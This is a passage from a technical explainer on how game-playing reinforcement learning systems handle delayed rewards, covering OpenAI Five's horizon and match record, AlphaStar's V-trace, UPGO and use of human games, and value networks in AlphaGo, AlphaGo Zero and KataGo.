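The other experiment was the one-against-one run without shaped rewards, which learned about ten times more slowly than usual. According to OpenAI, the agent reached a TrueSkill of 70, compared with 90 for the best agent with shaping, and its progress stalled somewhat in the middle of training. These ratings are on a different scale from the five-player ones, where the hand-written program is rated 105 but loses to amateurs. In the one-against-one game, 70 was semi-professional level. OpenAI did not report the horizon for this run.

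### What the style of play can tell us

In a June 2018 post, OpenAI also noted that the agent's heroes gathered to attack towers, giving up gold they could have collected elsewhere. OpenAI said this supported its belief that the system was "truly optimizing over a long horizon".

However, the designers had given the agent a direct reward for towers. Under the weights in the later paper, ignoring the adjustment for game time, the lowest-valued tower is worth 2.25 points to every hero, the same as 375 gold. If that reward is 90 seconds away, a hero should be willing to give up about 98 gold for it with a horizon of 67 seconds, and about 306 gold with a horizon of 444 seconds. A longer horizon makes the trade more attractive, but the trade can also be worthwhile with a horizon of about a minute. Heroes also receive two-thirds of the reward gradually as the tower loses health, before it falls.

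Berner and colleagues interpreted a similar habit in the opposite way. They saw the heroes' early tendency to crowd into one lane as short-sighted because it left gold uncollected elsewhere. Five heroes moving down a lane together can therefore look patient or impatient, depending on what the observer thinks they are giving up.

The agent's style changed during training in a way that suggests more foresight. Early versions prioritised large group fights over gathering resources. They either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind, couldn't recover and lost after more than 45 minutes. Later versions still fought in large groups when they were well ahead, but avoided fights and collected resources when they were behind. One would expect this change from a lengthening horizon, but also from any agent that was getting better at the game. Berner and colleagues warn that the style is hard to analyse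 rigorously and was probably influenced by the shaped reward.

Even the final agent used items and slow-recharging abilities more readily than human players, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. Discounting could explain this, since it favours a benefit now over an equal one later. But the humans may have been too cautious. A hand-written script also restocked the agent's consumable items for part of the game, so the agent lost less by using them.

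The rules at the time also encouraged haste. Until August 2018, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items. *The International 2018* (OpenAI, 2018) attributes the agent's high-pressure style to the resulting constant supply of healing items, which let heroes keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat.

### Why the match results don't settle the question

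OpenAI Five's record against human teams seems at first to tell a simple story about long games.

| Date | Opponents | Result for OpenAI Five | Length of games (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience teams | 4 wins | 15 to 32 |
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators and former professionals | 2 wins, 1 loss | Wins 22 and 25, loss 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 win, 2 losses | Win 17, losses 39 and 49 |
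| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, Chinese professionals | 2 losses | 52 and 46 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 wins | 32, 48 and 49 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 wins | 24 to 28 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3 wins | 17 to 32 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 wins | 21 and 38 |

Through August 2018, every win in this list took less than 32 minutes and every loss took more than 35. In October the agent won two games of more than 48 minutes. A longer horizon might explain this change, if early versions could not look far enough ahead to play a long game, but the game lengths alone don't prove it.

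The length of a game is hard to interpret because it depends partly on how well each side plays. An aggressive team that gets ahead wins quickly, but if its attack fails, the opponents have time to recover and the game lasts longer. The obvious cause of one long loss, in the third game on 5 August, was the deliberately bad set of heroes that the audience chose for OpenAI Five. According to OpenAI, the agent estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began. Most importantly, the published schedule gives the horizon at the start and end of the main training run, but not on the dates of these matches.

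The two losses at The International, the annual world championship, come closest to looking like a failure of long-term play. OpenAI reported that the agent had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. The agent then lost the first game to what the company called high-level strategic pushes by the human players. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* contrasts kills with gold, which buys upgrades, and notes that repeatedly killing weak support heroes matters less than killing the important ones. It also reports that both human teams spent some time trapping the bots in situations they couldn't escape.

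But both the agent and the game were changing during the week of these matches. On 17 August the team moved the agent to a new version of Dota 2, and the next day they replaced the five couriers with a single one that enemies could kill. In the last few days they also adjusted the learning rate by hand, hoping for a surprise improvement, which Berner and colleagues later described under the heading "Bloopers". After the first loss, engineers changed the reward system as well, according to The Register (2018). OpenAI did not blame the courier change for the losses. It thought the agent needed more training and bug fixes, and that the team should remove the remaining hand-written logic.

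When OpenAI Five beat OG eight months later, OpenAI credited the improvement to eight times more training compute. The team had also doubled the size of the LSTM on 26 August 2018, three days after the second loss, which raised the parameter count from 44 million to 157 million. The version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the version that lost in August, although OpenAI noted that these games used the newer version of Dota 2, which favoured the newer agent. The horizon may well have risen in the meantime too, but its effect can't be separated from those of the extra compute and the larger LSTM using the match results.

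OpenAI Five then faced a much wider range of opponents in public games, playing 7,257 games against 3,193 teams in four days and losing 42. This record slightly overstates its strength, because opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games and Berner and colleagues counted these as wins. It lost about 1% of the remaining games. Only 29 teams beat it, so at least one won more than once and may have found a weakness it could exploit again. We can't tell from the win count whether any such weakness was related to distant consequences.

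### What a longer horizon costs

Whatever a longer horizon adds in skill, the extra noise it brings has a price in training data.

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) measured this drawback in a task where looking ahead has no benefit. At each step, the agent sees a random handwritten digit, names it and immediately receives 1 point if the answer is right. No answer affects any later digit or reward, so the ideal discount factor γ is 0. When γ is above 0 and λ is 1, the algorithm also credits each answer with points for later answers, which adds only noise. They defined a horizon length h by γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1) and varied it from 1 to 256.

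They showed mathematically that, for a simple learning algorithm in this kind of task, the variance of the training signal is approximately

Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2).

Here Σ is the noise inherent in the task and Π reflects the noise from crediting the wrong actions. At h = 1 the bracket is zero, and for large h it grows almost linearly. Using k times as much data offsets a k-fold increase in variance, so the data needed should also be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h. For example, if Π is one hundredth of Σ, a horizon length of 100 needs about twice as much data as a length of 1, and a length of 1,000 needs about eleven times as much. The number of steps the agents took to reach 99% accuracy followed this pattern closely, though less so at short horizons and for larger networks.

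If the same rule held for OpenAI Five, raising the horizon from 180 to 840 seconds would require at most about 4.7 times as much data. That is a big extrapolation, because the longest horizon in the digit task corresponds to about 17 seconds of Dota 2. OpenAI Five also used a λ of 0.95, which keeps most of the noise from distant rewards out of the advantage estimates, so a longer horizon would mainly make the value function's prediction problem harder.

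Hilton and colleagues suggest that γ sets only an upper limit on a task's actual horizon. They speculate that, within that limit, the horizon depends on how delayed the rewards are for the skills the agent is currently learning. This delay may increase during training, as the agent masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to slower ones. If so, that would be a reason to raise the horizon in stages, as OpenAI did.

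How much harder learning becomes as the horizon grows depends heavily on the setting. Wang (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that the number of samples needed can grow only logarithmically with the horizon. The proof applies to tabular problems, in which the learner can treat every situation separately, and assumes that the total reward stays within a fixed range. It relies on an algorithm that evaluates every policy in a large set, which would be impractical in Dota 2. At the other extreme, *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that for language-model agents, the variance of the final result can grow exponentially with the number of interactions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) rejects any universal multiplier based on the horizon alone, because the variance also depends on the baseline that the algorithm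 subtracts and on the situations that the agent encounters. That seems right, given how much the other two results differ.

Errors in the value function can also build up. Park, Frans and colleagues studied this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), using a simulated combination lock where one of two actions moves the agent a step forward and the other sends it back to the start. They trained agents on locks of 256 to 4,096 steps with no discounting. As the locks got longer, performance fell faster for agents that bootstrapped after every step than for those that bootstrapped after every 64 steps. In simulated robotics tasks, several standard methods stayed far below full success even when trained on a billion recorded steps, while methods that shortened the chain of predictions did much better.

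OpenAI Five also had a long chain, yet it improved at horizons of thousands of steps. A likely reason is that it kept playing new games. If its value function overrated a situation, the agent would tend to seek it out and the results would reveal the error, whereas the agents of Park and colleagues learned from a fixed dataset. But shortening the chain also has a risk. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an algorithm whose objective covers only segments of a fixed length may fail to distinguish the best policy from a worse one, even with unlimited data.

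Researchers have since found a similar trade-off in language-model agents, where "horizon" usually means the maximum number of interactions in an episode rather than a discount setting. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), a fixed limit of 20 interactions made credit assignment noisy and slowed learning at first. The longer limit eventually improved performance in complex tasks that required exploration but made little difference in simpler ones. Lengthening tasks gradually can help. In *h1* (2025), training on chains of up to three maths problems raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *Elastic Horizon* that success rates rose with the interaction limit and then levelled off, much as OpenAI Five's gains shrank at longer horizons. They expect the levelling-off point to move as an agent improves, because a more capable agent can solve tasks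 that take more steps.

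## How did AlphaStar learn from a result known only at the end of the match?

AlphaStar's main reward came at the end of the match. It got no reward for gathering resources or winning a fight, whereas OpenAI Five received rewards for towers, gold and experience throughout a game. DeepMind used human games to get AlphaStar to a level where it could learn from the end-of-match reward.

In the standard form of StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on buildings, soldiers, research and more workers. A player who loses every building loses the match. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. Players see enemy units only where their own units can see them. They spend much of the early game on things that help only later. For example, a building that produces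 flying units gives no benefit until the player has those units and uses them well.

A StarCraft II match lasts about ten minutes, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019). AlphaStar chose when to observe the game next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it made roughly 1,600 decisions in a ten-minute match. Each decision had about 10²⁶ possible combinations of what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait afterwards.

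Matches can also last much longer. DeepMind's January 2019 post *AlphaStar*, about an earlier version, mentions games of up to an hour with tens of thousands of moves. An hour contains only about 9,700 decisions at 370 milliseconds each, so those moves are probably the game's time steps, which last 45 milliseconds.

The earlier version won all ten of its test matches against two professional players. The final version played anonymously on the official game server and ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

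### One reward at full weight

AlphaStar received a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with a discount factor of γ = 1. Vinyals and colleagues left out the discount "to accurately reflect the true goal of winning games".

A discount would have changed which strategy is best. Suppose a win gives +1 and a loss −1, and an agent can either attack early, which wins 70% of the time and ends the match after ten minutes, or build up its economy, which wins 80% of the time and ends it after twenty. Without a discount, attacking is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and building up is worth 0.6. With OpenAI Five's final horizon of 840 seconds, attacking is worth 0.20 and building up 0.14, so the agent should attack even though it would lose more often. A discount would also reward a losing agent for prolonging the match, because a later −1 counts for less.

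With γ = 1 and no other rewards, the return at every moment is the final result of the match. The value function therefore predicts the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. If we ignore draws, which are rare, a value of 0.4 means a 70% chance of winning.

This reward also weakens the usual argument for discounting, which is that discounting reduces variance. The variance of a single result between −1 and +1 can't exceed 1, however long the match lasts. But that result is the only feedback on about 1,600 decisions, most of which barely affect it.

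None of AlphaStar's published ablations (tests that remove or change one part of a system) varies the discount, so we don't know how much the choice mattered. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a smaller replication by the Chinese company Tencent, also used γ = 1. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained StarCraft agents on recorded human games, some with a discount of 0.99995 per game step. This gives a horizon of 15 minutes, so at the start of an average 11-minute match, the result has a weight of 47%.

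### Learning from an older version's games

Each AlphaStar agent in training played 16,000 matches at once. The machines running these matches fetched new parameters every ten seconds and sent sequences of play to a central learner, which used each sequence twice. The learner was therefore always improving the current policy with games from a slightly older one. OpenAI had dealt with this mismatch by keeping its data very recent. DeepMind also corrected for it, using a method named V-trace.

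For every action in the data, V-trace compares the probability that the current policy would choose it with the probability under the policy that actually did:

ρₜ = min(π_current(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ), 1).

If the current policy is half as likely to choose the action, ρ is 0.5. The corrected estimate of the return then adds up the TD errors δ, the step-by-step changes in the forecast, and gives each one less weight the more the two policies have diverged on the way to it:

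V(sₜ) + ρₜδₜ + ρₜρₜ₊₁δₜ₊₁ + ρₜρₜ₊₁ρₜ₊₂δₜ₊₂ + …

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that this resembles an ordinary λ-weighted return in which λ adapts to how far the data departs from the current policy. When the current policy agrees with the one that generated the data, the estimate uses what happened later in the game; otherwise it relies on the value function.

In StarCraft, V-trace falls back on the value estimate too soon. Sending a soldier to one point on the map instead of the point next to it makes almost no difference to the match, but V-trace treats these as different actions. If the current policy has come to prefer the neighbouring point, ρ drops although the play is practically the same. The ratios also multiply across the parts of an action and across successive actions. If an action has three parts, and the current policy is 0.8 times as likely to choose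 each of them as the policy that played the match, the combined ratio is 0.51. After ten such actions the weight is about 0.001, so later events in the match have almost no influence on the update.

Vinyals and colleagues made two changes. First, they applied the correction separately to the type of action, the delay before the next one, and everything else. In the example, each part would then keep a weight of 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11, after ten actions. Second, they used V-trace only for the policy and trained the value function by TD(λ) without correction. The value function therefore makes predictions for a mixture of recent versions of the agent, which is slightly wrong, but later events in the game can still affect its training on earlier positions.

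The article gives the value of λ only in a separate pseudocode file, but almost any value would make predictions at the start of a match rely heavily on bootstrapping. Even at λ = 0.99, a result 1,600 decisions away directly enters the first prediction's target with a weight of about one ten-millionth, and the rest of the target comes from later predictions.

Results from a much simpler StarCraft II agent suggest that this reliance can hurt training. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for StarCraft by Abstract Forward Models and Transfer Learning* (2019), an episode had only about 300 steps, and training sometimes deteriorated at λ = 0.99, which gives the final reward a weight of 5% at the first step. Raising λ to 0.9995 increased that weight to 86%, and learning became faster and more stable.

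### Giving credit for a good run of moves

AlphaStar's policy also received an "upgoing" policy update, or UPGO, which Vinyals and colleagues introduced. It makes an action more likely if a good stretch of play followed, even if the agent later threw its advantage away. The update moves the policy's parameters θ in the direction

ρₜ (Gᵁₜ − V(sₜ)) ∇_θ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where the last factor is the direction that makes action aₜ more likely. The upgoing return Gᵁ is

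- rₜ + Gᵁₜ₊₁, if Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ≥ V(sₜ₊₁);
- rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁), otherwise.

Q is the estimated value of taking a particular action. It would be hard to learn directly with so many possible actions, so AlphaStar estimated it as the reward plus the forecast value of the next situation, rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁). The return keeps including later rewards as long as each following action is at least as good as forecast. At the first action that is worse, the forecast made just before it replaces the remaining rewards. In TD(λ) terms, λ is 1 when the following action is at least as good as forecast and 0 when it is worse.

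Suppose the agent has five decisions left in a match. The first three are good and raise the forecast from 0 to 0.1, then 0.3, then 0.5. The fourth is a mistake that lowers the forecast to 0.2. The fifth is another mistake, and the agent loses. The table shows the advantage of each action under three rules, with ρ set to 1.

| Action | Forecast before → after | One step only | Actual result | UPGO |
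|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 → 0.3 | 0.2 | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 → 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 → 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 0.2 → loss (−1) | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Learning from the actual result penalises all five actions, including the three good ones. A one-step estimate scores each action by its immediate effect, so the first action gets little credit for the position it prepared. UPGO credits that action with the whole rise to 0.5 without penalising it for the later mistakes. This suits actions whose benefits take several steps to appear, such as constructing a building to produce a new kind of unit.

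UPGO also overestimates, on average, how well things turned out. Forecasts rise and fall with luck and with the opponent's mistakes, and UPGO keeps following the lucky rises but stops at the unlucky falls. Its estimates depend on the value function, so if the forecast wrongly rises when the agent builds something useless, UPGO passes that error back to the actions that led there.

### A value function that could see both sides

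AlphaStar's policy saw only what a player could see. During training, its value function also received the opponent's observations.

AlphaStar's value function used the opponent's observations as well as the agent's to reduce variance. Suppose an opponent secretly builds invisible soldiers and attacks two minutes later. With only the agent's view, the value function can't distinguish this match from one in which no attack is coming. Its forecast stays near zero until the soldiers arrive, then collapses, and the algorithm penalizes whatever the agent was doing at that moment. If the value function's input includes the opponent's base, the forecast starts to fall when the opponent commits to the attack. It rises if the agent then builds something that detects invisible units, so the algorithm can reinforce that choice long before the attack.

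None of this gave AlphaStar hidden information in its matches, because it didn't use the value function during play. Choosing actions required only 55 million of the system's 139 million parameters. AlphaStar didn't compare forecasts before acting, and whatever it had learned about distant consequences was already in the policy.

Han and colleagues gave their value network only a short summary of the opponent's side, mainly its unit counts, upgrades and resources. The network was about 33 times smaller than AlphaStar's, and the agent still won nine of its ten games against two players ranked at master level, just below grandmaster. They did not test this change separately, but the result suggests that a value network may need only a rough picture of the opponent's strategy.

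### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues ran their ablations in a simplified setting, with one map, only Protoss-against-Protoss matches, and 10 billion training steps. At the learner's usual speed, this training takes a little over two days, compared with 44 days for the full system. To test the learning rules, they trained each version against the same ten opponents, whose parameters stayed fixed.

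| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| V-trace alone | 49% |
| With TD(λ) added for the value function | 73% |
| With UPGO also added | 82% |
| Value function without the opponent's observations | 22% |

The experiment in the last row apparently used all the learning rules, since its baseline also won 82%. If so, hiding the opponent's side from the critic lowered the win rate more than removing TD(λ) and UPGO together. The critic's ability to tell winning positions from losing ones seems to have mattered more than the exact rule for passing its forecasts back.

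UPGO's nine-point gain is harder to interpret. The test measured wins, not which actions received better credit, so UPGO may have helped with slow investments or sped up learning in general. We also can't tell from two days of training against ten fixed opponents whether the gap would have lasted.

V-trace may be replaceable. Han and colleagues swapped it for PPO, the algorithm OpenAI Five used, while keeping UPGO, and saw little difference over five days of training.

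### What human games had already worked out

Even with these learning rules, AlphaStar would probably have failed without human data. Vinyals and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building flying units, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so reinforcement learning will discourage it from building them. To discover that flying units can be worth building, the agent would have to find, by chance, a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. DeepMind wrote in October 2019 that without some prior knowledge there would be "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies.

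The prior knowledge came from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Before any reinforcement learning, AlphaStar learned to predict what the human player did at each moment. It then trained on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. The resulting agent already ranked above 84% of human players.

Imitation avoids the credit assignment problem. The learner gets immediate feedback on every decision by comparing its prediction with what the human did. If good players have learned over years of play that constructing a certain building in the third minute wins games in the twelfth, the agent can learn to construct it without connecting it to a win.

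Human data also shaped the reinforcement learning that followed, in two ways. First, training penalized the agent whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitating policy. The penalty used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It applied throughout training, so the agent could not easily forget strategies it wasn't yet good at.

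The second was a set of pseudo-rewards. For a given match, DeepMind took a summary of one human player's strategy, which the paper calls z. The summary listed the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order, and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. The agent received z as an input and earned extra reward for staying close to it. Each kind of pseudo-reward was active only 25% of the time and had its own value function, separate from the one that predicted the result. In some training matches the agent had no z and was free to choose its own strategy, as it was when it played humans online.

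AlphaStar therefore learned from pseudo-rewards as well as from the result. Like OpenAI Five's shaped rewards, the pseudo-rewards gave feedback during the match, but they rewarded AlphaStar for resembling a human plan rather than for reaching goals that the designers had chosen.

The ablation of human data used Elo ratings. On this scale, a program that never acts scores 0, the game's "very easy" built-in opponent scores 418, and its "elite" opponent scores 603.

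| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitating policy | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for departing from that policy | 1,400 |
| With the strategy summary z | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was still weaker than the "very easy" opponent after 10 billion steps. When the agent started from imitation but had no penalty for departing from human play, reinforcement learning added only 84 points to what imitation had achieved. The penalty added another 380. A good starting point was therefore not enough by itself, and reinforcement learning was much more effective when the penalty kept the agent near human play.

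OpenAI's small Dota 2 run learned to beat a hand-written program without shaped rewards or human games, so learning from the result alone isn't necessarily hopeless. The two games and training setups are too different to compare directly, and a longer StarCraft run might have got further.

In their replication, Han and colleagues found that following human plans too closely also holds an agent back. With the pseudo-rewards always on, their agent kept to human openings but improved much more slowly. With them on 25% of the time, it drifted away from those openings and became stronger. They also found that when they copied AlphaStar's training method with far less computing power, the agent failed to discover some important decisions. One was to upgrade the main base after seeing signs of enemy flyers, which leads, two steps later, to a unit that counters them. An agent makes that choice perhaps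 once in thousands of steps, so they wrote rules for a few such situations and trained the agent to follow them until it had explored these choices enough.

### The opponents determine the future

In StarCraft, the value of a position depends on the opponent. Suppose an opening always beats nine kinds of opponent and always loses to a tenth. If all ten are equally common, the opening is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the tenth appears in half of all matches, the opening's value falls to 0.

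AlphaStar's opponents came from a "league" that grew to almost 900 saved versions of agents. The main agents played about a third of their matches against current main agents and most of the rest against saved versions, with harder-to-beat versions chosen more often. Other agents, called exploiters, trained specifically to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. An opening with a serious weakness would soon meet opponents that exploited it, and the value function would learn to rate it lower. The value function had to predict results against a changing mixture of opponents that was deliberately made difficult.

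In the simplified setting, a league of main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding exploiters of the main agents raised it to 1,693, and adding exploiters of the whole league raised it to 1,824. An agent trained only against its latest version reached 1,519, almost the same as the league of main agents, but it forgot more. Its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for an agent that also trained against past versions.

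An agent can still learn expectations that are too specific to its training opponents. At one stage, Han and colleagues' main agent built defences against flyers whenever its opponent walled off its base, even before it had seen any flying units. A strong exploiter in the league at the time was walling off its base and then attacking from the air. A wall therefore predicted an air attack in training, but a human might wall off a base for another reason.

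### When the agent can't play new games

Mathieu and colleagues tested how much a value function can help an agent that learns only from recorded games. They trained one to predict the results of human matches, and it correctly predicted the winner at 72% of moments. The game's matchmaking system pairs players of similar skill, so guessing would be right about half the time, and early in a match there may be little to indicate who will win.

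Even this modest forecast improved play. An agent that only imitated human players won 88% of its games against a strong built-in opponent, and one that also used the value function to improve on imitation won 98%. The value function had to stay fixed, because when the researchers kept updating it to follow the changing policy, the agent improved at first and then got worse. A likely reason is that the new policy favoured actions that were rare in the recordings, where the forecasts were unreliable and no new matches could correct them. AlphaStar, which kept playing new matches, trained its value function alongside the policy without this problem.

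Mathieu and colleagues found that bootstrapping worked best for another of their agents, which searched through possible future moves, when it used a prediction from 512 observed steps later, or about half a match. By comparison, OpenAI Five's advantage estimates relied mostly on predictions after about 20 steps.

They also describe the win-loss signal as weak when the recordings cover a wide range of skill. The winner of a match between two beginners would lose to the loser of a match between professionals, so a win doesn't show that the winner's decisions were good. They trained an agent to imitate either winning or losing play depending on an input, but it seemed to ignore the input. The best agent trained only on recordings reached an Elo rating of 1,578 in their tests. The final AlphaStar, which used orders of magnitude more computing power and a separate network for each race, reached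 2,968.

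## How well do Go value networks foresee the end of the game?

Go is a cleaner test of long-range prediction than Dota 2 or StarCraft II, because both players see the whole board and chance plays no part. The players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty intersection next to it (its liberties). At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround, and the player who moved second usually gets 7.5 points of compensation, called komi. Only the final score counts, so a player can lose twenty stones in one corner and still win by half a point.

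The best Go programs have been stronger than any human for years, and their value networks predict the results of ordinary games well. But researchers have found positions in which their predictions stay wrong almost until the program loses.

### A forecast, and a search to check it

AlphaGo received a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, defined the value of a position s as

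v(s) = E[z | both players follow policy p from s],

where z is the final result and E stands for the average. As with AlphaStar, there is no discount, so the value is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

A value network's forecast depends on who plays the rest of the game. Ideally it would give the result under perfect play, but nobody can compute that for a full-sized board. AlphaGo's value network learned to predict the results of games in which its strongest policy network played both sides. A position that loses against perfect play can therefore have a high value if that policy network would never play the winning reply.

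AlphaGo's value network could learn to predict the result of a game without bootstrapping. The policy network needed about 3 milliseconds per move and could finish a typical game in half a second, so every training position came with the actual result of its game.

During play, AlphaGo combined its value network with a search through possible continuations. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games and the program could examine only a tiny fraction of them. The policy network narrowed the search to promising moves, and the value network predicted the outcome from the positions reached, so the search could stop before the end of the game.

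The method, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), adds one position to the tree at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest sum

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of earlier visits. The search mostly follows the policy network at first, but as visits accumulate, u shrinks and the choice of move depends more on Q. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program evaluates it and updates Q for all the moves that led there. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

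Suppose the value network rates the position after a capture at 0.8, but rates the position after the opponent's strong reply at −0.6. After one visit to the first position and three to the second, the capture's average value, Q, is (0.8 − 3 × 0.6) / 4 = −0.25, and the search turns to other moves. Looking one move further corrected the forecast only because the network rated the later position correctly.

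AlphaGo also used rollouts, in which a much weaker policy plays the game to the end at 2 microseconds per move. It averaged the rollout's result with the value network's forecast, and this mixture won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one of the two. Silver and colleagues explain that the value network estimates the result if strong players finished the game, while a rollout gives the exact result when weak players finish it.

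### Why AlphaGo memorised whole games

The AlphaGo team first trained the value network on complete human games from KGS, an online Go server. The network's mean squared error, the average squared difference between its forecast and the result, fell to 0.19 on the training games but never went below 0.37 on the test games. The network had memorised results instead of learning to judge positions.

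Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. The team's KGS data contained about 30 million positions, but at 150 moves per game, these came from only about 200,000 games, each with one result. A network that can recognise a game from a distinctive arrangement of stones in one corner can give the right result for every position containing that arrangement. This lowers the training error without improving the network's predictions for new games.

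To prevent this, the team generated 30 million games of self-play and took one position from each, so recognising a game no longer helped the network predict its result. The error was 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on the test data. The gap between the two fell from 0.18 to 0.008, which is the best evidence that the change worked. The fall in the test error is harder to interpret, because games between two copies of one policy may be easier to predict than games between humans.

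Silver and colleagues compared the value network with rollouts on positions from expert human games, grouped by the number of moves already played, from about 15 to more than 285. A single forecast from the value network was consistently more accurate than the average result of 100 fast rollouts. This makes sense, especially early in the game, when each rollout has to play hundreds of moves with a policy that matches the human expert's move only 24% of the time.

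Rollouts by AlphaGo's strongest policy network were more accurate than the value network, but the value network came close with 15,000 times less computation. That is about the expected factor, because playing out 100 games of 150 moves takes 15,000 evaluations of the policy network. The value network, which had in effect done this work during training, needs only one evaluation to make its forecast.

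### One network trained on its own games

The first AlphaGo still relied on a lot of human knowledge. Its policy network began by imitating human experts. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, AlphaGo's networks also received 48 input features for each point on the board. Some of these described ladders, which are chases in which one player repeatedly threatens a group that is trying to escape.

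AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, needed neither human games nor these features. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that takes in the stones on the board and the recent moves, and outputs both move probabilities p and a value v. It started with random play and trained on games against itself, with 1,600 search simulations per move. Training minimised

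(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term moves the value towards the game's result z. The second moves the probabilities towards π, the proportions in which the search visited each move. The last penalizes large parameters θ. The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so the network improves by learning to imitate it, which makes the next search stronger. AlphaGo Zero dropped rollouts and evaluated new positions with the value output alone.

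Memorisation of game outcomes could have returned with AlphaGo Zero, because it trained on positions from all stages of its games. In the first three days it drew about 1.4 billion samples from 4.9 million games, or roughly 290 per game. The policy term in the loss, which gives each position its own target, probably helped prevent memorisation, as did the constant supply of new games.

In a comparison on fixed data, combining the two networks reduced the value error and raised AlphaGo's playing strength by about 600 Elo points, but made move predictions slightly less accurate. On the scale Silver and colleagues used, a player rated 200 points higher wins 75% of the time. They attribute part of the gain to more efficient computation, but consider it more important that the network had to learn one representation for both tasks.

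A larger version, after 40 days of training, reached a rating of 5,185 with search. Without search, playing the move with the highest probability, it reached 3,055, which is more than 2,000 points lower and slightly below the first AlphaGo with search (3,144).

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late, although human beginners learn them early. A ladder is a chase that can run across the entire board, and a single stone in its path can decide who wins.

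### What KataGo learned besides who won

An AlphaZero-style program learns only one thing about the result of each game, namely who won. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, tried to get more out of each game with KataGo, an open-source engine. In addition to the winner, KataGo's network predicts who will own each point on the board at the end and what the final score will be. Its training adds the ownership loss

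−w Σ o(l, p) log ô(l, p),

summed over every point l and both players p. Here o is 1 if the player ends up owning the point, 0 if the opponent does and 0.5 if they share it, ô is the network's prediction, and w is a weight. For the score, the network assigns a probability to every possible margin. One part of the loss rewards putting probability on the exact margin and another rewards coming close.

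Suppose Black loses a game because a group of 20 stones in one corner dies unexpectedly. If the network learns only from the result, the training signal shows that its forecast was too optimistic, but not which part of the board it misjudged. With ownership targets, the signal also shows that its predictions were right for most of the 361 points and badly wrong in the corner. As Wu explains, the largest corrections then concern that area, so the network should need fewer games to learn from the mistake. Ownership targets help narrow down where on the board the game was lost, much as a good value function helps narrow down when it was lost.

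Wu tested this by removing one technique at a time in training runs of about two days. Without the ownership and score targets, KataGo's rating was 1,139 instead of 1,329, and it needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach a given strength. This was the largest effect among the six techniques he tested. Global pooling, which lets the network combine information from the whole board, was close behind at 1.60. These factors are approximate. The runs reached roughly human professional level, so the extra targets helped well beyond the beginner stage.

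Later versions of KataGo also predict how the evaluation will change in the near future. KataGo's methods document gives the target for turn t as a weighted average of the search's evaluations from that turn on:

(1 − λ) Σ λᵏ · (search value at turn t + k), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Three outputs use different values of λ, so their averages extend about 6, 16 and 50 turns ahead. For the shortest, λ is about 5/6, which makes 1/(1 − λ) about 6 turns. This is a form of bootstrapping, but it doesn't shorten the horizon of the main forecast, which still predicts the final result.

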